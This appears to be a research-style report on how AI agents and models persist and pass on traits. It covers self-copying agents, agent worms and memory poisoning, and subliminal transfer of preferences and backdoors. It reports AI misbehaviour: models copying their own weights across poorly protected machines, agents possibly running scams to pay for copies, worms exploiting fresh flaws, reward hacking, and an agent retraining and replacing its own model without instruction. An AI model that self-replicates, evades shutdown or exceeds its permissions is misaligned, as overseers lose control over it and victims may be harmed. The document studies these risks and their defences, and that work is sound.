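*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) sorts an agent's knowledge of itself by where it is stored. The agent's memory of its own past is mainly in saved files and in the text the model is currently working on. Its goals, beliefs and self-description may be in those places or in the model's weights, which also hold its general knowledge and tendencies. Text files can therefore preserve most of an agent's history but only part of its character.

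According to *Personality self-replicators*, the files that make an OpenClaw agent unique total about 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words. A model with 54 gigabytes of weights is about a million times larger. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the weights would take 12 hours to upload and the text files 0.04 seconds. An agent with a long history has more text, but even a megabyte would take only about a second.

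### What changes when the model does

An agent may behave differently from one run to the next, even with the same model and notes. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that a model can give different answers to an identical request, and that small, irrelevant changes in wording can disrupt an agent's plans. Switching to another model can change the agent's behavior more.

Operators who upgrade a model usually load the old persona, memory and rules onto the new one and expect the agent to behave as before. Kang and Hsu (2026) tested this assumption in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, using three open-weight models in 12 regulated fields. Over 5,760 runs, they checked whether agents kept to their rules under pressure. Some changes of model, but not all, significantly altered the agents' decisions. The same files greatly improved one model's compliance but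 had a negligible effect on the other two. Every model claimed to comply fully, so asking the agents would not have revealed the difference.

Suppose the travel company's agent has a rule against giving refunds without a manager's approval. A new model might repeat the rule word for word and still give an unapproved refund when a customer gets angry enough. The files contain the rule, but the old agent's firmness in applying it came partly from the old model's weights.

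The new model may also have trouble using the old notes. Many agents find relevant notes through an index of numbers that represent each note's meaning, and a different indexing model may produce incompatible numbers. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends rebuilding such indexes completely and testing the new model on the old notes. If information seems to be missing, the operator should check whether the agent never wrote it down, the software failed to retrieve it or the new model misread it. Information the agent never wrote down can be recovered only from the original sources, so the paper also recommends keeping a protected history of them where policy allows.

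### Text is easier to copy than weights

*Personality self-replicators*, published in March 2026, considers what might happen if agents began copying their own files. In its simplest example, which is harmless, a user asks her agent to put a copy of itself on a rented server, and the agent does so overnight using her account. In the morning she has two agents with the same personality. It would be more worrying if she lost track of the copies, or if they started running scams to pay their costs.

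The essay mainly argues that this takes much less skill and hardware than copying weights. The agent has to move a few small files, start freely available software on another computer and pay for the server and the model. The author thinks current models are well able to do the technical steps, though paying the bills over a long period may be harder. The copy needs no graphics chips of its own, and the agent doesn't have to break into the servers that hold the weights. An agent built on a closed model could therefore spread this way even though it can't reach its own weights. RepliBench had already considered this case in 2025, as the essay's author later acknowledged.

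Such a copy still depends on somebody else's model. If the provider blocks its requests, the copy has notes but no model to act on them. The agent's software can get around a block by switching to a different model. Providers will also have less control as open-weight models improve, because a copy that runs one on a computer it controls has no provider to block it.

This is partly why the author expects copied weights to matter more as models become more capable. An agent that can run its own model is much harder to shut down, so an agent working against people would usually do better to copy weights if it could. The author compares agents that copy only text to computer viruses, which lose people money, waste their time and damage trust but don't threaten civilisation. The author thinks a model able to copy its own weights would have to be advanced enough to pose a real risk of takeover.

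Palisade's experiment two months later makes that last claim doubtful. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, copied its own weights through three poorly protected computers in a row. Models may therefore be able to copy their weights earlier than the author expected, and when they are much less dangerous than the essay assumes.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how soon text-copying agents would be a problem. One, who used an OpenClaw agent for research, thought the danger was still low because capable models were expensive and the agent kept stopping to ask permission. This reader expected that to change in six to nine months, once open-weight models, whose safeguards people can remove, caught up with the best models of the time. That period is nearly over, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has since completed the whole worm cycle in Anthropic's simplified test, which suggests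 that the reader was right to expect rapid progress.

Another reader doubted that agents could get past the checks websites use to keep out bots, and expected that failed attempts would give people time to study the problem. RepliBench offers some support for that doubt, since the models it tested had trouble with identity checks.

A third reader thought the essay was too optimistic about shutting agents down, because providers can't stop an agent that moves between them or falls back on a local model. The author agreed that a large and varied population of agents would be much harder to stop, but put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams started by people. This was mainly because only a few companies then offered models good enough for long tasks, so they could still intervene effectively.

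### Text that spreads between agents

Text can also spread through agents that are not trying to copy themselves. In 2024 Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with Morris II, a piece of text named after the 1988 Morris worm. The text caused an AI email assistant to repeat it in the assistant's own messages and carry out a harmful instruction. The model both followed the text as an instruction and copied it as data, as von Neumann's machine did with its tape.

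The researchers tested Morris II in a controlled system using 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 steps, the text kept copying itself and carrying out its harmful instruction nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiment showed that such a worm is possible, but it did not involve public email systems. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

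An agent with lasting memory can keep harmful text long after the conversation in which it arrived. *PerMIT* (2026) explains that the text may do nothing until a later session, so defences that check each exchange separately are not enough.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) combined persistence in memory with spread between agents. In controlled tests on three open-source agent frameworks, text passed between different frameworks in three steps, without anyone having to act after the first exposure. The agents took only actions that their permissions allowed, and the attack exploited no conventional software flaw, so ordinary access controls were not enough to stop it. Zha and Wang notified the maintainers and withheld the frameworks' names and the attack text.

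Harmful text in an agent's saved memory makes deletion harder, because an operator who shuts down the compromised agent and restarts it from that memory may bring the text back. Changing the model doesn't remove the text, although the new model may respond to it differently.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that searching an agent's memory for suspicious text can fail because a planted note may look harmless until something triggers it, and the agent may have rewritten it in its own words. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that routinely shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions, and that a compromised agent could still appear useful in its normal work.

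Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten model families on 1,227 cases in *MemPoison*. In some cases, the harm came from several notes in combination, and in others a note had no effect until a particular situation arose. They concluded that defences need to adapt to context instead of relying on fixed filters.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) describes defences that can act when the agent stores a note, when it retrieves the note, or just before the note affects an action. Labels recording a note's source are useful at all three stages. Under the approach in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, text from an untrusted source can't authorise an action, and it keeps its label when the agent rewrites it. For example, the travel company's agent could remember a customer's claim that a manager had approved a refund, but that note alone wouldn't authorise the payment.

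Zha and Wang also block untrusted text from returning to an agent that can still take risky actions. They lock important configuration files and restrict what an agent can do after it has read outside material. They report that these measures stopped every attack chain they demonstrated while preserving ordinary work. They also prove that worms of this kind can't persist and spread if software applies the labels and restrictions correctly. Real software may not do so, and the tests used the researchers' own attacks, so other attacks might still succeed.

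A defence may block the harmful action but leave the text in memory, where it could affect an agent that lacks the same protection. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) therefore scores separately whether an agent stores the text, what remains in its memory, and whether it later acts on it. The study compares six defences on nine open-weight models over 5,040 runs.

### Notes left for later copies

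Notes can also help copies do better than the agents that made them. In Anthropic's October 2026 study, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded at a set-up task 45% of the time, while later generations succeeded up to 84% of the time. The chance of three set-ups in a row succeeding would be about 9% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one. The 84% is the best result from the later generations and doesn't show that each generation improved on the one before.

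The notes work as instructions, much as a departing employee's handover notes help a replacement avoid the same mistakes. They are also a kind of inheritance, because a later copy receives something an earlier copy learned. This is closer to human culture than to genetic inheritance, since parents don't normally pass on what they have learned through their genes. The notes would probably help just as much if an unrelated model had written them.

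A model that writes notes can deliberately make a useful change without altering its weights, whereas von Neumann's machines changed only through copying mistakes. But the model can also pass on bad advice, and the rise to 84% doesn't show that improvements would keep building up over many generations.

Deleting the copy that first solved a problem does not remove the solution if its notes survive. Deleting the notes as well would probably make later copies less successful, at least until one of them solved the problem again.

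### Is the successor the same agent?

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can migrate to a new model, because the agent consists of its identity, memory and executable code, while the model and harness are replaceable. The paper distinguishes migration from restarting, replication and descent. If the travel company moves its agent to a new model and closes the old instance, the agent has migrated. If the company keeps both running, it has replicated the agent. A new agent that starts with only some of the old one's notes is better described as a descendant.

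The paper's main definition of continuity also requires the right authority to run the agent, so a stolen copy would presumably not count as a continuation, even if it had every file and behaved identically. This is a sensible rule for deciding which instance may act for the company, but it would not help a customer whom the stolen copy had cheated.

How closely a successor behaves like the old agent depends on the models involved, as Kang and Hsu show. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* notes that changing the model leaves most of an agent's information about itself in place but can alter how the agent uses it. It therefore makes sense to treat survival through notes as a matter of degree. A successor's own opinion about whether it is the old agent is weak evidence, because a model may claim the name and past it reads in a file, whichever model wrote the file.

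An operator can contain an agent without settling whether its successor is the same agent, but a wrong assumption can do harm. An operator who assumes that a new model means a new agent might leave dangerous notes in place for the new model to follow, while one who thinks the same notes guarantee the same agent might rely on safety tests of the old model. Kang and Hsu recommend testing what an agent does after each change of model.

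The question of identity could matter more if an agent acted on its answer. An agent that regarded any model that read its notes as itself might accept the deletion of its weights but try to preserve the notes. Guarding the weights would not prevent this, so its operator would also have to monitor the notes it left for later instances.

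## Do deleted models leave traces in the data that later models learn from?

An agent's notes help a successor only if somebody keeps them and passes them on, but any developer can collect a model's output from a public web page and train a new model on it, even years after the old model was deleted.

Suppose customers of the travel company post 500 of its agent's emails on a review site, and the company then deletes both the agent and its model. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, copies the site. A developer removes duplicates, spam and perhaps pages on unwanted topics from the crawler's collection, and uses the rest for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. At 200 words each, the emails come to about 130,000 tokens. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained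 models that are small by current standards on 500 billion tokens of web text. The emails would be about one part in four million of that text.

The new model might learn a fact from the emails, such as the company's refund policy, and its style might shift very slightly towards the agent's. If many pages showed the same behaviour, the model might learn that too. But it would not get the old model's weights or the agent's customer records, and it would not continue what the agent had been doing.

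A popular model leaves far more text than one company's agent. FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) cites a study by Dolezal and colleagues, who classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They also found signs that such text makes the web more uniform in meaning and more cheerful. Pew Research Center's *how much of the internet is written with ai* gives a much lower figure, 9% of a random sample of English-language pages in June 2026, mainly because the sample includes old pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew also found 35%, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and they are not a random selection. These figures cover all AI models, so a single deleted model accounts for only part of them.

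### Learning from a teacher on purpose

Distillation passes on much more of a model than a web crawl does, because the developer chooses one model as the teacher and trains another, the student, to imitate it. Developers usually do this to get most of a large model's performance from a cheaper one.

The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, or also from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. If the teacher continues "My favourite fruit is the" with "mango", the text shows only that word, while the probabilities also show how likely "apple" was. A student therefore learns more from each example when it has the probabilities.

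After deletion, a teacher model can't produce more outputs for a student to learn from. A developer who saved a large set of its answers can still train on them, but can't ask new questions to fill the gaps. Web pages contain only text, and nobody chose that text to teach a student everything the old model could do.

### A favourite animal hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

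1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as the panda. This model was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers 30,000 times.
3. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student on those lists. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction.
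5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student trained on lists from a model that had no such instruction.

Students often named the teacher's favored animal at a higher rate than control students did. The effect could be very large when the researchers used politicians instead of animals. One student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The lists themselves showed almost no sign of the teacher's preference. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones, it did hardly better than guessing.

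*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, the preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, helps explain why the starting point matters. Its score for pandas is a + b, and the number it writes is a + 2b. To raise the teacher's score for pandas, training increases both weights by 1, which also increases the number by 3. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to write the teacher's number. Its own number has to rise by 3, so training increases both weights, and its score for pandas rises too. A student with different starting weights might already write a number larger than the teacher's. Training would then lower its weights, and its score for pandas would fall.

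The general argument has the same form:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights, w. Training on the trait moves the teacher a short distance d, to w + d.
2. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output therefore changes by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output.
3. The student is still at w, so its output differs from the teacher's by Jd. Ordinary training (*gradient descent*) changes each weight according to how much that would reduce the difference, which moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. (Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped.)
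4. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change d shows whether the two point the same way. The result is the squared length of Jd, which is never negative.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the unrelated inputs were. If the teacher's change was a single training step towards the trait, the student's step also moves it towards the trait, or at worst has no effect on the trait. If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, its J and its distance from the teacher are also different, so the product can be negative.

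*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this argument covers only the first training step, near the shared starting weights, while real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested later steps with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had one output for each digit and three spare outputs that stood for nothing. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit during training, but it recognised 55% of them on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

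Kitkana and Arora also measured whether each step of the student's training pointed towards better digit recognition. They found that 78% of steps did, but only very slightly. When they removed that slight component from every step, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before but recognised only 10% of the digits. Its earlier ability to recognise digits had come from these small components adding up over many steps.

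*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a more detailed version of the argument for networks of this kind. This version predicts that more of the skill transfers when there are more spare outputs, and that noise works better than real images because it exercises every part of the network. The paper's experiments agreed with both predictions.

### How far the effect extends

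Van der Weijden and colleagues found the effect strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B. For some preferences, the effect was reversed. Qwen students trained on the lists of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

The effect may also depend on how the developer fine-tunes the student. Most of these experiments used *LoRA*, which saves computing by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the model seeing the same standing instructions in training and in the test. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched and in 13% when the researchers left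 them out, compared with 9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models when all the weights were trained.

Whether subliminal learning needs LoRA matters for deleted models because pretraining changes all the weights. If it does need LoRA, pretraining on an ordinary web crawl could hardly pass on a deleted model's traits. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer when training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model. Differences in model size or training settings may explain the conflicting results.

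Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can pass from teacher to student through numbers even when the two models don't share starting weights, though the effect is usually very weak. In their experiments with Pythia models, 97% of students that started as the same model as the teacher ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The share was 19% for students that differed from the teacher in both starting weights and the order of their training data. Among these successful students, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points in the first group and by less than one point in the second.

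Unrelated student models did much better when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for text they had written themselves. In that setting, students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. But the teacher has to be running to supply those probabilities, so models can't learn from it this way after its last copy is deleted.

A teacher can pass on skills and habits through unrelated data, as well as a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and its student learned from number lists that contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5%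 of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A hidden rule like this, which changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears, is called a *backdoor*. In a third experiment, a student trained on number lists cheated in 58% of chess games, compared with 11% for the model it started from. The students in the French and chess experiments were also given the teacher's probabilities, which a web page wouldn't include.

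Text on the web also gets edited, quoted in part and mixed with other people's writing. Small changes probably don't always destroy the hidden signal, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that changes such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text do. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's lists with random numbers that occurred about as often as in the originals, and still got 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose that had been filtered.

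Even so, the students in these experiments learned from one teacher at a time, while a web crawl mixes thousands of sources. A model is much more likely to pick up a deleted model's hidden traits from direct training on a large set of that model's answers than from a web crawl, especially if both models came from the same base model.

A developer can't rule out a hidden trait in a dataset by training one student model on it and not finding the trait. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from the data even when the student's behaviour had hardly changed. The trait was in the data, so a different student might have acquired it.

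### What happens over many generations

If models keep learning from earlier models' output, what they learn becomes less varied. Researchers call this *model collapse*. A model's output is a sample of what it could have written, so it can miss rare things, such as an unusual word. A model trained only on that output won't learn the word, and neither will a model trained only on the second model's output. In the extreme case, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, the model ends up producing a single token every time.

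A simple example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose we draw M numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve that describes people's heights, for instance), fit a new curve to them, draw M numbers from the new curve, and so on. The fitted curve's *variance*, which measures how spread out it is, is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Because that mean is in the middle of the sample, the numbers are on average slightly closer to it than to the mean of the curve they came from. The expected variance is therefore multiplied by (1 − 1/M) in each generation.

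With M = 100, the factor is 0.99, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, of the original. This is an average over many repetitions, raised by a few that keep a wide spread. A typical repetition ends with about 13%. Larger samples slow the loss, and with M = 1,000 the expected variance after 100 generations is still about 90% of the original.

Statisticians often correct the shrinkage by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. This keeps the expected variance constant, but chance errors still build up, and the variance still shrinks in a typical series of models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk of the model's parameters that speeds up when the fitting is biased.

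All this assumes that each generation learns only from the one before. If half of each generation's 100 numbers are instead fresh draws from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value. Similarly, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that models' errors keep growing when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but soon level off when it is added to the original data. Adding data is closer to how the web works, since old pages remain and people continue to write new ones. However, a model trained on too much synthetic text still performs worse than one trained on real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

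If later models learn only from one another, whatever was unusual about a deleted model is likely to disappear first. If they also learn from plenty of human writing, the deleted model's share of their training data shrinks as new text is added.

### Five ways for a model to reproduce

Hintze compared training a new model with other ways a language model might reproduce. Several of these use a *genome*, a text that describes how to build and train the next model.

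| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Train a new model on the genome | The genome, sometimes with errors | Evolves; in one population, the share of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations |
| Copy the weights with random changes | The weights, slightly altered | Populations died out, stopped changing, or improved a little and stalled |
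| Teach a new model | The genome and part of the knowledge | Copies the genome almost exactly but loses much of the knowledge |
| Copy the weights, then fine-tune the copy | The weights and a changing set of training text | Not tested |

Exact copies of a weight file don't differ, so selection can't favor one over another. Adding random changes to the weights didn't solve the problem, because most changes that had any effect damaged the ability to reproduce. In 12 populations, a change to the copying program switched off the random changes. Those populations then made perfect copies and stopped evolving.

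Teaching is the closest of the five to a later model learning from an earlier one's output. For this test, Hintze used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million weights. The child had the same design but started from random weights. It trained on up to 2 billion tokens of the parent's text, along with the parent's probabilities, and was regularly trained to write out the genome.

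After about a billion tokens, most of the copies of the genome that the child wrote were usable, and many were exact. It learned much less of everything else. After 2 billion tokens, it beat guessing on seven standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. On a test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, for example, the child would score 35%. The child kept more of the facts its parent predicted most confidently, and it resembled the parent least on the kinds of text the parent seldom wrote unprompted.

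Training this one child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a hundred of them on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. More training might not close the gap with the parent. Hintze's best estimate is that the child would level off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but the ceiling is uncertain because a straight line fits the data equally well.

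The parent in this experiment was also too small to write a genome, so Hintze had to fine-tune it to produce one that a much more capable model had written. The smallest model that wrote a working genome itself had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the parent.

A deleted model would be a worse teacher than Hintze's parent model was. The parent was running throughout, so it could generate as much text as the child needed and supply probabilities for every token. A deleted model can contribute only the text that people happened to save.

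### What later models learn from writing about AI

A deleted model can also influence later ones through what people wrote about it. For example, company reports and news articles now describe the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, and developers may well train on these accounts. A later model could learn from them that AI systems behave badly, and then behave that way when asked to act as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

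To test it, they pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, including stories about evil machines. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to design its own successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developer's.

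The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. Tice and colleagues' invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios, but not those in the second.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

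Removing ordinary writing about AI improved the model's choices, so that writing had made them worse. But adding examples of bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on the second set. Adding good examples worked far better than filtering and was easier. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text, much of it presumably harmless. Many of the good examples showed an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, and a model trained on no text about AI gets no such examples.

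After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. One possible reason is that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

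This is good evidence that text about AI can change a model's choices, but it doesn't show how a current agent would act. The models were small, the researchers trained only one of each kind, and picking between two written answers is much easier than carrying out a long task. The researchers also didn't test records of real misbehaviour separately from fiction. The filter removed both together, and the invented documents included research papers, news articles and film plots. It is still unknown whether a true report of an AI breaking into a server affects later models more than a science-fiction story does.

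A related result suggests that how a text explains bad behaviour also matters. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned to *reward hack*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. Learning this led the models to misbehave in other ways too. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that separated reward hacking from being bad in general. However, Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not stop one kind of bad behaviour from leading to others in a similar way.

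Filtering is more useful for removing specific knowledge than general attitudes. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might remove detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when someone is watching. But a filter that searches by topic would miss a preference hidden in lists of numbers, because the lists don't mention the topic.

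### Inheritance rather than survival

These traces are better called inheritance than survival, a word that fits a copied weight file or a restarted agent. Even Hintze's child model, which learned from a parent that was still running, lost most of what the parent could do. Text on the open web usually passes on very little from any one model.

When a developer deletes a model because of a fault, other models it has already trained on that model's answers may still carry the fault. If the fault was a backdoor, they may have acquired part of it even if nothing in the answers looks suspicious. The FTC's order against Everalbum addressed a similar possibility by covering every model developed even partly from the forbidden data. A company could apply the same rule by recording which models learned from which and testing a deleted model's descendants for the fault, starting with those that share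 its base model.

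## What does a running copy gain by reading the internet?

A copy that keeps running after its developer deletes the original can still read web pages if it has an internet connection and a harness that can fetch them. This becomes more useful as the copy ages, because its weights contain nothing about events after its training ended. A model trained in 2026 and still running in 2029 would be three years out of date on software, prices and laws unless it looked them up.

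When people say a running copy "absorbs" the internet, they may mean that it reads a page, saves notes about it or changes its weights. These differences matter a great deal for a copy that has to keep itself running.

### Reading, saving notes and training

Suppose a stranger is running a copy of the travel company's agent, and a customer asks about an airline's new baggage rules. The harness fetches the airline's page and adds it to the model's *context*, which is all the text the model is working on at that moment. The model can now answer the question, but its weights haven't changed, and the information is gone once the harness clears the context or the instance stops. If the harness saves a summary to a file, later instances can read it. Someone could also train the model further until it answered correctly without the page in its context.

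| | How long it lasts | What it costs | Whether another copy gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | Until the page leaves the context | About a second of computing on a data-centre chip | Only if someone copies the current context too |
| Saving notes | As long as the file exists | Very little storage, plus the cost of reading the notes each time | Yes, if someone sends the file |
| Further training | As long as the changed weights exist, unless later training overwrites it | Minutes to weeks of computing, often on several chips | Yes, for copies of the changed weights; older copies need a new file |

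Reading takes little computation because the model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A page of 1,500 words is about 2,000 tokens, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 10¹⁴ operations to read it. An Nvidia A100 running at 40% of its top speed does that in under a second.

### Software flaws newer than the model

The best evidence that reading could help a copy spread is the Toronto worm's use of three software flaws newer than its model's training. They became public in April and May 2026, and Guan and colleagues put each on a separate machine. With public information about the flaws available to it during the experiment, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. Its success rate over all attempts on the network was 44%, so a flaw's newness was evidently no great obstacle. (Two of the three flaws were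 of a type that the worm handled well anyway, which may explain the higher figure.)

The researchers supplied the information, so the result doesn't show that the worm could have found it on the open internet. The machines also ran no antivirus or active firewall software.

Even so, the result matters for how quickly people need to install security updates. Like Conficker, the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so installing one update blocked that way in. A worm that can use new advisories may gain another way in whenever somebody publishes a flaw, and each update closes only one of them.

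Guan and colleagues suggest that such a worm could start using a flaw within hours of the flaw's publication, but they didn't test this, and their worm took about five days to reach half of their network. A slower worm could still find unrepaired machines. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025, those organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully repair one rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that these data come from before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI doesn't explain the delays.

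Attackers were already getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the security company Rapid7 found the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the same government list fell from 8.5 days to 5. The figure covers only flaws that reached the list, and attackers may have been using some of them earlier.

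In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the list, gave federal agencies new rules for installing updates. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time defenders have after a fix comes out. The shortest deadline is now three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, and agencies may put off fixing less risky flaws to meet it.

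### What further training costs

Training costs more than reading because the computer also has to work out how each weight should change. The usual estimate is six operations per weight for each token, two for reading the token and four for working out the changes. For a model with 27 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, or roughly 770 million words, this gives:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations

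An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic, the job takes 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days. The time is proportional to the amount of text, so a million tokens would take about 22 minutes.

These figures cover only the arithmetic. A common way of training all the weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores several other numbers alongside each one. For this model that comes to 432 gigabytes. An A100 has at most 80, so holding it all would take at least six chips, even though one could do the arithmetic in 15 days. Fine-tuning with LoRA needs much less memory, but the computer still has to run every token through the whole model.

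Copies scattered across other people's machines could keep reading much more easily than they could keep training. Many machines that can run a model can't train it, and an owner may switch one off halfway through training. Any training that did finish would change only one copy. Sending its new weights to another copy would take 12 hours over the slow home connection considered earlier, and copies training together as one model would have to exchange changes to their weights repeatedly. If each trained alone, they would gradually become different models, and a change to the weights worked out for one might not suit the others, though all of them could still use a note in plain English.

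A company that runs many instances from one file doesn't have this problem, because replacing the file updates them all. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that replaced the file it ran from without being told to. The same open-weight model ran both the agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong, and the researchers asked the agent to make it work. The agent had access to the weights and training tools. It fine-tuned the model and installed the new version, which then ran both the application and future instances of the agent.

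Agents were more likely to propose further training when they had training tools and weights available, and less likely when there was an obvious way to repair the application's ordinary code. They were also less reliable at completing the update than at proposing it. The experiment shows that an agent may decide on further training as part of ordinary work, but the researchers had supplied everything it needed.

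### Models that keep learning after release

Researchers call the ability to keep learning from new material *continual learning*. They have worked on it for decades, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported early in 2026 that the experimental systems were still far from the scale of a consumer product. Developers still updated their models by retraining them and releasing a new version.

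Much of the recent progress in continual learning has come from methods that don't change the model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a shift towards agents that store what they learn in the harness (the software around the model) as memories, reusable skills and revised instructions. A surviving copy could keep learning this way without any training hardware.

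The main difficulty with changing the weights is *catastrophic forgetting*. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so training that improves one can damage others. One study in the survey found that reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge got worse as researchers fine-tuned models on a series of new tasks. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. But some of the apparent loss may be recoverable. Another study found that models sometimes kept the underlying knowledge but stopped applying it properly to the old task.

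Several methods reduce forgetting. *Replay* mixes some of the old training text with the new, and in one study it let models with up to 10 billion weights learn from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. *On-policy* methods, which train a model on answers it has just produced, tend to cause less forgetting than training on answers collected beforehand. So a developer doesn't always have to repeat all of the original training, as Transformer suggests. But developers of open-weight models often keep their training data private, so a copy might have to use similar text from the web instead.

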